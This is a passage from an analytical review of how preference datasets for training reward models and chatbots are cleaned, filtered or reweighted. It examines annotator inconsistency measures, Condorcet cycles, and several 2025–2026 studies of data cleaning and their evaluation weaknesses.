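The half with lower ratios rated the requests 13.19 points more harmful on average than the half with higher ratios. Across all annotators, the correlation between the ratio and the average harm rating was −0.65. Everyone rated the same 150 requests, so the gap cannot come from one half having seen milder ones. Removing the half with higher ratios would raise the average rating by only half this gap, or about 6.6 points.

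Ghafouri and colleagues argue that pooling all annotators' ratings gives unstable, permissive judgements as much weight as consistent ones. If they are right, a safety team should want to exclude inconsistent annotators, because doing so would remove errors that make dangerous requests look acceptable.

Random errors are unlikely to have caused the gap, however. The 14 requests in the seven pairs have an average rating of about 55. If the other requests are similar, the permissive half of annotators gave an average rating of about 49 and the other half about 62. Ratings made by moving the slider at random average 50, so the permissive half's average would be no lower than 50 even if all its ratings were random. But random ratings would not separate harmful from harmless requests as clearly as these annotators did. Errors could explain the gap only if they tended to go in one direction, for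 example if people who did not understand a technical request tended to call it harmless.

The filter may instead remove people who sincerely consider fewer requests harmful. Otto's average rating is 24 points higher than Nina's and his ratio is much lower, even though Nina pays closer attention to severity. Strict annotators can get low ratios because they rate nearly everything in a serious theme highly, while more lenient annotators give high ratings only to the worst requests. The ratio adjusts for how widely each person's ratings vary overall, so the size of this effect in PluriHarms depends on how the themes divide the requests.

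Some evidence suggests that leniency is a lasting view. Li and colleagues found that men, liberals and more educated annotators gave lower harm ratings, although personal traits explained only about 2% of the variation. They also used OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to predict each annotator's ratings of 50 requests. The predictions missed by about 20 points on average when the model was given 100 of that person's other ratings, and by 25 when it was given everyone's average ratings instead. So people differ in ways that carry over from one request to another. Repeating this test separately for the two halves would show whether the more permissive annotators are harder to predict.

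The best test would be to have the same people rate the same requests again a few weeks later. Annotators with a lenient view would give similar low ratings both times, unlike annotators without a view. Two other tests need no new data. If the ratio measures contradiction, annotators with high ratios should account for most of the large gaps on the three equivalent pairs. Their ratings should also follow the intended severity within each theme less closely than other people's. This last test would be rough because a language model set the intended severity levels, which have a correlation of only 0.59 with the average human rating.

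Until someone runs these tests, the results don't justify removing the permissive half. They show that filtering by the ratio would make the dataset stricter, but not that it would make it more accurate.

### The 18.6% of flipped labels

According to the main text, filtering out high-inconsistency annotators changes the majority verdict on 18.6% of requests. The appendix describes a simulation that repeatedly drew five annotators and counted a request as harmful if at least three rated it above 50. Compared with drawing from all annotators, drawing only from the half with low ratios changed 17 verdicts, and drawing only from the half with high ratios changed 11.

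Removing the less consistent half of the annotators produces 17 changes across the 150 requests (11.3%), and removing the other half produces 11 (7.3%). Together these make 28 changes, or 18.7%, which suggests that the headline figure combines them. But no filter removes both halves, so the relevant figure for a team that removes the less consistent annotators is 11.3%.

Some of those 17 changes would probably have happened with any split. If 52 of 100 annotators call a request harmful, the majority in a random half of them will call it not harmful more than a quarter of the time. PluriHarms deliberately includes many disputed requests, so close votes are common. Comparing the two halves with random halves would show how many of the 17 changes are due to the ratio.

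### Who has a high ratio

Ghafouri and colleagues found almost no relationship between the ratio and demographic or psychological traits among 97 PluriHarms annotators. Education made no clear difference, unlike in some of the health surveys. The estimated ratio was 0.044 higher for women than for men, which could be due to chance. If a filter on the ratio removed lenient men, one would expect the opposite difference.

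The researchers conclude that inconsistency is not specific to particular demographic groups, and that their results rule out moderate or large predictors of it. The sample is too small to fully support this. The difference between women and men plausibly ranges from about 0 to 0.09, and 0.09 is one standard deviation of the differences between annotators. For Black and LGBTQ annotators, the ranges extend to about 0.11. If two groups differed by one standard deviation and the ratios followed a bell curve, a cut-off that removed 20% of one group would remove 56% of the other.

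The ratio is strongly related to how harmful people consider the requests, so even a much larger study with the same result would not show that the filter is neutral. The filter could change the results while leaving the demographic balance much the same, as in the Canadian health survey.

### Repeat checks during annotation

For new datasets, Ghafouri and colleagues propose a repeat check, which compares two judgements of the same item and so avoids the ratio's main weakness. The cheapest version repeats 5% to 8% of each annotator's items, in a later session if possible and otherwise after at least 20 other items. They recommend at least 15 to 20 repeats per person. On a 100-point scale, they suggest treating a difference of up to 15 points as consistent and one of more than 30 as inconsistent.

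In their example, five annotators rate 2,000 items each at $0.50 per rating. Repeating 5% of the items adds 500 ratings, which raises the cost from $5,000 to $5,250. Each annotator then has 100 repeats, which is plenty. The same percentage gives far fewer repeats per person when many annotators each rate fewer items. PRISM participants rated about 46 answers on average, so 5% would be two repeats per person, and in PluriHarms it would be seven or eight. That few repeats per person are enough to estimate how noisy the whole dataset is, but not to decide whom to remove.

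Twenty repeats are not many either. Suppose annotators choose between two answers and must make the same choice on at least 14 of 20 repeated pairs to pass. Only 6% of people who click at random will pass. But annotators who repeat their choice 68% of the time, the average in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling*, have a 47% chance of failing.

A more thorough version adds reworded copies of 10% to 15% of the items, to find questions whose wording changes the answers. Ghafouri and colleagues put the extra cost at 15% to 25%, although their worked example comes to 7% to 10%, plus a few hours of skilled work to write the copies. A version for research repeats 20% to 30% of the items after one or two weeks and includes interviews with 10 to 20 annotators about how they understood the task. It roughly doubles the cost of annotation.

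Ghafouri and colleagues acknowledge that the cheapest version of their checks cannot distinguish non-attitudes from constructed preferences. This is a serious limitation because they recommend excluding non-attitudes but asking a better question when preferences are constructed. Repeat checks also miss stable misreadings of a question. Strict thresholds remove valid judgements along with noise, so Ghafouri and colleagues advise teams to review flagged annotators and items before excluding any. A team can also keep inconsistent annotators and give their judgements less weight in training. Ghafouri and colleagues did not test whether filtering or weighting would produce a better reward model.

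## Experiments that clean or reweight preference data before training

Several research teams have trained models on cleaned preference data and measured the results. Some of their cleaning methods detect cycles, but a dataset can contain cycles even when no annotator contradicts themselves.

### Pooled cycles

Suppose three groups of annotators rank the answers about the broken heating, and everyone follows their own ranking on every pair.

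| Share of annotators | First | Second | Third |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% | A | B | C |
| 35% | B | C | A |
| 25% | C | A | B |

Of all annotators, 65% prefer A to B, 75% prefer B to C, and 60% prefer C to A. These majority preferences form a pooled cycle, also known as the Condorcet paradox, even though each annotator's own preferences are transitive (a TSR of 1). *Theoretical Tensions in RLHF* (Xiao, Shi and colleagues, 2025) cites a proof that even with only three annotators, the probability of such a cycle approaches 1 as the number of answers grows. When three annotators rank three answers at random, the probability is only 1 in 18.

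An obvious repair is to delete the smallest majority, the 60% who prefer C over A. The remaining majorities, A over B and B over C, give exactly the ranking of the 40% group. A Bradley-Terry model fitted to the remaining votes predicts that 85% of people would choose A over C, when only 40% do. Other ways of handling the same votes produce different winners.

| Treatment | Top answer | Predicted share choosing A over C |
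|---|---|---|
| Keep every vote | B, narrowly | 57% |
| Replace each split with the majority's choice | None, all equal | 50% |
| Delete the votes on A and C | A | 85% |

B comes first when every vote counts because it wins 55% of its comparisons on average, against 52.5% for A and 42.5% for C. This average is called the Borda count. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* proves that direct preference optimisation (DPO), which trains a chatbot on the pairs without a separate reward model, ranks answers by their Borda count. Similar reasoning applies to reward models. The ranking therefore depends on how often the dataset compares each pair, even with unlimited data, and deleting a pair reduces that frequency to zero.

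Xiao and colleagues favour replacing split votes with the majority's choice, because an answer that beats every other answer by a majority then always gets the top score. Suppose 60% of annotators rank three answers A, B, C and 40% rank them B, C, A. A beats both others by 60 to 40, so majority labels put A first. Keeping every vote puts B first, because everyone prefers B to C. That result fails Xiao and colleagues' standard. But 40% of annotators rank A last and nobody ranks B last, so someone who wants the chatbot to serve both groups may prefer to keep every vote.

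### Removing cycles from a model's judgements

Yu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *ELSPR*, remove cycles from the judgements of a language model, Qwen2.5-Max, so no human annotator loses a vote. They wanted to train a smaller model to judge chatbot answers by imitating the larger one. Their method has four steps:

1. Qwen2.5-Max compares every pair of answers to a question, in both orders. If its choice changes with the order, the pair counts as a tie.
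2. An algorithm finds groups of three or more answers in which a chain of wins or ties leads from each answer to every other. It ignores groups that consist only of ties.
3. Within each group, it counts each answer's wins, with ties counting for both sides. An answer with more wins now beats one with fewer, and equal counts become a tie.
4. The cleaned dataset keeps only the original judgements that match these new results.

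In an example from the paper, answer E beats the other four. Among those four, B beats A and D, D beats A and C, A beats C, and C beats B, so B and D have two wins each and A and C have one each. The filter discards C over B because B has more wins than C. It also discards B over D and A over C because the answers in each pair have equal wins. Deleting C over B alone would have removed every cycle. If the data contain a single cyclic triad, its three answers have one win each, so the filter discards all three judgements and does not impose anyone's ranking.

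The filter removed about 20% of the training data. Yu and colleagues then had the trained models judge new answers and measured the share of answers that belonged to the groups found in step 2. This share was 50.5% for models trained on the filtered data and 64.3% for models trained on all the data. Removing a random 20% made little difference, so the choice of what to remove mattered. But we would expect a model trained on data with fewer cycles to produce fewer cycles. The measure also counts triads with two ties and one win, which a careful judge can produce.

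Human judgements provide a more independent test. Four people had each judged about 650 pairs of answers, and Yu and colleagues compared the models' choices with the majority judgement among three of the four at a time. Average agreement rose from 66.5% to 67.1%, or about four more pairs out of 650. A model that had learned the preferences of someone who often disagreed with the majority would have scored lower on this test.

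In *Taming the Judge* (Liu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025), a judge model compares several of a chatbot's answers to the same question during the chatbot's training. An algorithm then removes the fewest judgements needed to eliminate all cycles and scores each answer by its wins minus its losses among the remaining judgements. In the example with five answers, it would remove only C over B. This is close to the 1961 proposal to count the fewest choices one would have to reverse. For a single cyclic triad, however, removing any one of the three judgements is enough, and the choice decides which answer wins. Because a single judge model provides no vote shares, none of the three is weaker than the others.

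The judge models that Liu, Zhang and colleagues tested produced such cycles on 4.9% of questions on average. The researchers report more stable training and better chatbots, but language models did the scoring, and each published score is the highest from any point in two training runs. These results concern the consistency of machine judges and are not evidence about which human annotators to exclude.

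### Relabelling and reversing pairs

In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, Liu, Zeng and colleagues (2025) cleaned human and machine judgements on a much larger scale. They collected 40 million preference pairs from more than 40 public sources and kept 26 million to train a series of reward models. Their method keeps, relabels, discards or reverses conflicting pairs rather than giving them less weight.

The first stage covers about a million pairs, including those that people had originally labelled. Annotators check some of the pairs against written criteria, with help from search engines and AI tools. Language models then label other pairs, using similar human-checked ones as examples. The researchers train a reward model on the machine-labelled pairs and test it on the human-checked ones. They then look for pairs similar to those the model got wrong to label next, and they repeat this process eight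 times.

The second stage is automated. Language models relabel a pair only if the reward model from the first stage disagrees with its existing label. The researchers also train another reward model on the human-checked pairs alone and use it to filter out pairs whose labels it contradicts.

The best model trained on the 26 million pairs averaged 85.8 on seven benchmarks. The best earlier open reward model, which was almost nine times as large, averaged 73.8. An experimental version that was also trained on some of the discarded pairs, with their labels reversed, averaged 88.6. In an earlier test, adding 12 million uncleaned pairs did not improve performance.

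A smaller experiment tested which part of the human work helped. The starting reward model scored 71.0. The score rose to 71.4 with pairs checked by annotators who saw only the conversation and the two answers, to 72.1 when annotators also had written criteria, and to 74.2 when they also had search engines and other tools. Cleaning by language models alone added 0.1. These gains suggest that many of the corrected labels were wrong about something checkable, such as a fact or whether a program runs, and correcting such labels doesn't remove anyone's preferences.

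The method is riskier on matters of taste. Annotators had to apply criteria written for each pair instead of their own preferences, and Liu, Zeng and colleagues accept that this may not fully capture minority preferences. They also acknowledge that some discarded pairs were neither wrong nor useless. Reversing a sincere judgement does more damage than deleting it. If 70 people prefer A and 30 prefer B, deleting 20 of the 30 judgements leaves a split of 70 to 10, while reversing them makes it 90 to 10.

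The seven benchmarks would not reveal this damage. Most have answers that their makers consider correct or better. PPE Preference instead contains 16,000 human votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where visitors compare chatbots, but it scores a reward model by how many votes the model predicts correctly. If 70% of visitors prefer A, a model that always predicts A gets 70% of those votes right. No model can do better, so the benchmark does not penalize a model for ignoring the other 30%.

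### Thirteen cleaning methods compared

In *Clean First, Align Later*, Yeh and Li (2025) compared 13 cleaning methods under the same conditions in a benchmark, PrefCleanBench. They applied each method to four preference datasets, some labelled by people and some by language models. They trained the language model Llama3-8B with DPO on the original and cleaned versions of each dataset. A reward model not used in the cleaning scored the trained models' answers. GPT-4o also compared answers from models trained on the original and cleaned data, using 200 prompts per dataset.

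The table counts the datasets on which cleaning raised the reward model's average score.

| How the method picks pairs | Improved when it removes them | Improved when it reverses them |
|---|---|---|
| Most of six reward models disagree with the label | 4 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| All six reward models disagree with the label | 1 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
| Reward models trained on the same data support the label least | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 |
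| GPT-4o disagrees with the label | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The prompt helps most in predicting the chosen answer, relative to the rejected one | 2 of 4 | 0 of 4 |
| The prompt makes the chosen answer too easy to predict, or does not help | 0 of 4 | Not tested |
| The prompt is simple | 3 of 4 | Not tested |
| The prompt resembles others already kept | 3 of 4 | Not tested |

Removing pairs on which most of the six reward models disagreed with the label was the only method that helped on every dataset. On PKU-SafeRLHF, a safety dataset, it raised the average score from 6.3 to 8.5, whereas reversing the labels on the same pairs lowered it to 3.2. Removal also helped with most other language models and training algorithms, but with one algorithm the score on HelpSteer2 fell from 6.9 to 4.3.

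Reversal did much worse here than in *Skywork-Reward-V2*, probably because many of the pairs had problems that a new label could not fix. When Yeh and Li read 50 pairs that the six reward models had flagged, they found many vague prompts and simple greetings. The two methods that use only the prompts also improved three of the four datasets. Much of the benefit of cleaning may therefore come from removing poor prompts, which doesn't require excluding any annotators.

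The scoring favours the winning method to some extent. The method removes human judgements that conflict with those of six reward models, and a seventh then scores the resulting chatbot. Yeh and Li chose the six from the RewardBench ranking, where Liu, Zeng and colleagues found that 16 of the top 20 models shared a base model or had very similar training data. If reward models favour the same kinds of answers, removing judgements that conflict with theirs will raise the score whether or not the annotators were careless. Yeh and Li also scored the chatbots with other reward models, but those may favour the same kinds of answers too.

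GPT-4o's comparisons are hard to interpret as well, because the published rate counts ties as successes. Two identical chatbots that tied on a fifth of prompts would each get 60%, and many of the published rates are between 55% and 70%.

Yeh and Li acknowledge that without known correct labels they cannot tell how many valid judgements each method removed. With two adjustable methods, they mostly got their best results by removing 20% to 30% of pairs. This is compatible with Fleisig and colleagues' advice to remove fewer than 5% of annotators, because Fleisig and colleagues checked whether the people removed were really spam annotators.

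In a related method, Lee, Son and colleagues (2025) train a model on a preference dataset and use it to select which of the dataset's judgements to keep. In *Preference Consistency Matters*, they report improvements of up to 33% on instruction-following tasks. They attribute inconsistent data partly to differences between annotators and partly to the many dimensions of preference, so this selection could remove some sincere disagreement.

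### Weighting annotators by estimated reliability

Reliability weighting keeps all annotators in the dataset but gives some annotators' labels more weight than others'. Huang, Zong and colleagues (2026) present one version, Reliability-Guided Preference Optimization, in *Reliability-Aware LLM Alignment from Inconsistent Human Feedback*. It assumes each pair of answers has one hidden correct label: the first is better, the second is better, or they tie. They describe this label as a statistical summary, not the only right answer, but the calculation treats departures from it as errors.

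For each annotator, the method estimates a table of probabilities, such as how often they choose B when the correct label is A. It starts with provisional labels, uses them to estimate everyone's table, uses the tables to improve the labels, and repeats until the estimates barely change. An annotator's reliability is their probability of giving the correct label, averaged over the three possible labels.

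This calculation can count a vote for a minority preference as evidence for the majority's preference. Suppose an annotator reliably prefers blunt answers while most people prefer gentle ones. The method may estimate that she picks B 90% of the time when A is correct and 10% of the time when B is correct. Her vote for B then multiplies the odds that A is correct by nine.

After choosing the labels, the method drops pairs labelled as ties and weights the rest by how far the annotators agree:

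weight = ½ × (1 + tanh(1 − H))

H is the entropy of the votes after the method has weighted them by reliability and left out ties. It is 0 when everyone agrees and 1 when the vote is evenly split. The function tanh rises from 0 at 0 to 0.76 at 1. For five equally reliable annotators:

| Votes | Weight |
|---|---|
| 5 to 0 | 0.88 |
| 4 to 1 | 0.64 |
| 3 to 2 | 0.51 |

A pair that splits 3 to 2 still has more than half the weight of a unanimous one. The two dissenting votes only reduce how strongly the pair pushes the model towards the majority's answer. If the model trained on all five votes, those two would push it towards the other answer.

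Huang, Zong and colleagues tested the method on MultiPref and HelpSteer2 with two language models and three training algorithms. It raised scores in 10 of the 12 combinations on Arena-Hard, a benchmark in which a language model judges responses to difficult prompts. For Llama-3-8B trained with DPO on MultiPref, the win rate rose from 43.7% to 46.6%.

Most of this gain came from choosing different labels and dropping more pairs as ties, not from the new weights alone. Without the step that estimates labels and reliability, the rate was 42.5%, lower than with no cleaning. With that step but without the weights, it was 45.4%. The share of ties rose from 12% to 29% on MultiPref and from 12% to 32% on HelpSteer2. A dropped tie may be a pair on which nobody had a preference, or one on which two groups had strong and opposite preferences.

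The HelpSteer2 results also raise doubts about whether the method works by finding unreliable people. That dataset does not identify annotators, so the researchers treated all the judgements listed first as one annotator's, all those listed second as another's, and so on. They see the gains as evidence that these stand-ins capture real differences in annotation, but dropping contested pairs could also explain them. On MultiPref, where the identities are real, most of the annotators with the lowest reliability scores had judged very few pairs, so excluding people below a cut-off would have removed them for lack of data.

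### Keeping cycles and several kinds of annotator

Some researchers change the model instead of the data. *Transitivity Meets Cyclicity* (Huang, Li and colleagues, 2026) keeps the Bradley-Terry model's usual difference between two scores and adds a second term that can represent cyclic preferences, much as HodgeRank splits an annotator's choices into two parts. Together, the two terms can reproduce the pooled cycle from the three groups exactly.

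| Comparison | Difference in scores | Cyclic part | Total | Predicted share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A over B | −0.09 | 0.71 | 0.62 | 65% |
| B over C | 0.39 | 0.71 | 1.10 | 75% |
| C over A | −0.30 | 0.71 | 0.41 | 60% |

The chatbot then learns a mixture of answers that no single answer would beat more than half the time. With no other constraint on training, it would give A 50% of the time, B 20% and C 30%, so each group would sometimes get its favourite. An ordinary reward model fitted to all the votes would push the chatbot towards B every time. But the new model can't distinguish the three groups, because the mix of people can't be worked out from anonymous two-way choices. It would make the same predictions if everyone had the same wavering, circular preferences.

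To test whether the model could learn cycles, Huang, Li and colleagues constructed some from a dataset that rates answers on several criteria. In each case, three answers formed a cycle and a fourth beat them all. The model learned these preferences faster and more accurately than an earlier model designed for cycles. This shows that the model can represent cycles, but not that cycles are common in human judgements.

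On RewardBench 2, which labels answers as correct or incorrect, the best version beat the strongest alternative by 1.23 percentage points with one language model and 0.85 with another. The researchers emphasise its results on questions with several equally good answers. The published percentages are consistent with a set of 102 such questions, which would mean the model got one or two more right than Bradley-Terry.

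The chatbot experiments provide little evidence that the cyclic part helps. The best training schedule gave it no weight at first and raised it gradually to only 42% of its full weight by the third and last round, when the ordinary scores had 158% of theirs. With the smaller of the two preference models, the chatbot trained on this schedule won 44.75% of comparisons on the benchmark AlpacaEval 2.0, against 43% when both parts had full weight throughout.

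A team can do more if it knows which kind of annotator made each judgement. *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* aims for the answer with the highest average score across all kinds of people. If each judgement comes with a second one by the same annotator, the team can partly correct the bias in DPO. If every kind of annotator judges every pair, the team can find the best policy given enough data, but only by learning from pairs on which all kinds agree. In the example with three groups, the groups disagree on every pair, so no data would remain. The paper proves that no direct method of this type is guaranteed to reach the best policy if it uses the other pairs. The alternative is to train a separate reward model for each kind of annotator, which takes more compute and storage.

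Xiao and colleagues propose a related goal, group preference matching, which is meant to make the chatbot's mix of answers fair to subgroups. They prove that ordinary reward modelling does not achieve it.

### Tests that could reveal a lost preference

The main results of all these training experiments are averages over the test items, which can stay the same while results get worse for one group, for example when 80% of annotators share one taste and 20% share another.

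| | Agreement with the larger group | Agreement with the smaller group | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model trained on all data | 75% | 65% | 73% |
| Model trained on filtered data | 77% | 57% | 73% |

To measure how much filtering worsens a model's predictions of minority preferences, a team would have to hold out some of every annotator's judgements before filtering. It would train one model on the filtered data and another on data with the same number of judgements removed at random, then compare how well each predicts the held-out judgements of different groups of annotators. It should group annotators by how often the filter removes their judgements, as well as by demographics.

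MultiPref would suit this experiment because it identifies its 227 annotators, who made about 180 judgements each on average. Holding out a fifth of these would give roughly 37 per person, too few to assess individuals. But the 45 people whose judgements the filter removes most often would have about 1,600 held-out judgements between them, enough to detect a fall in agreement of several percentage points. Random clickers could not cause such a fall, because they would agree with either model about half the time. A shared habit, such as choosing the longer answer, could, so the team would have to test for that separately.
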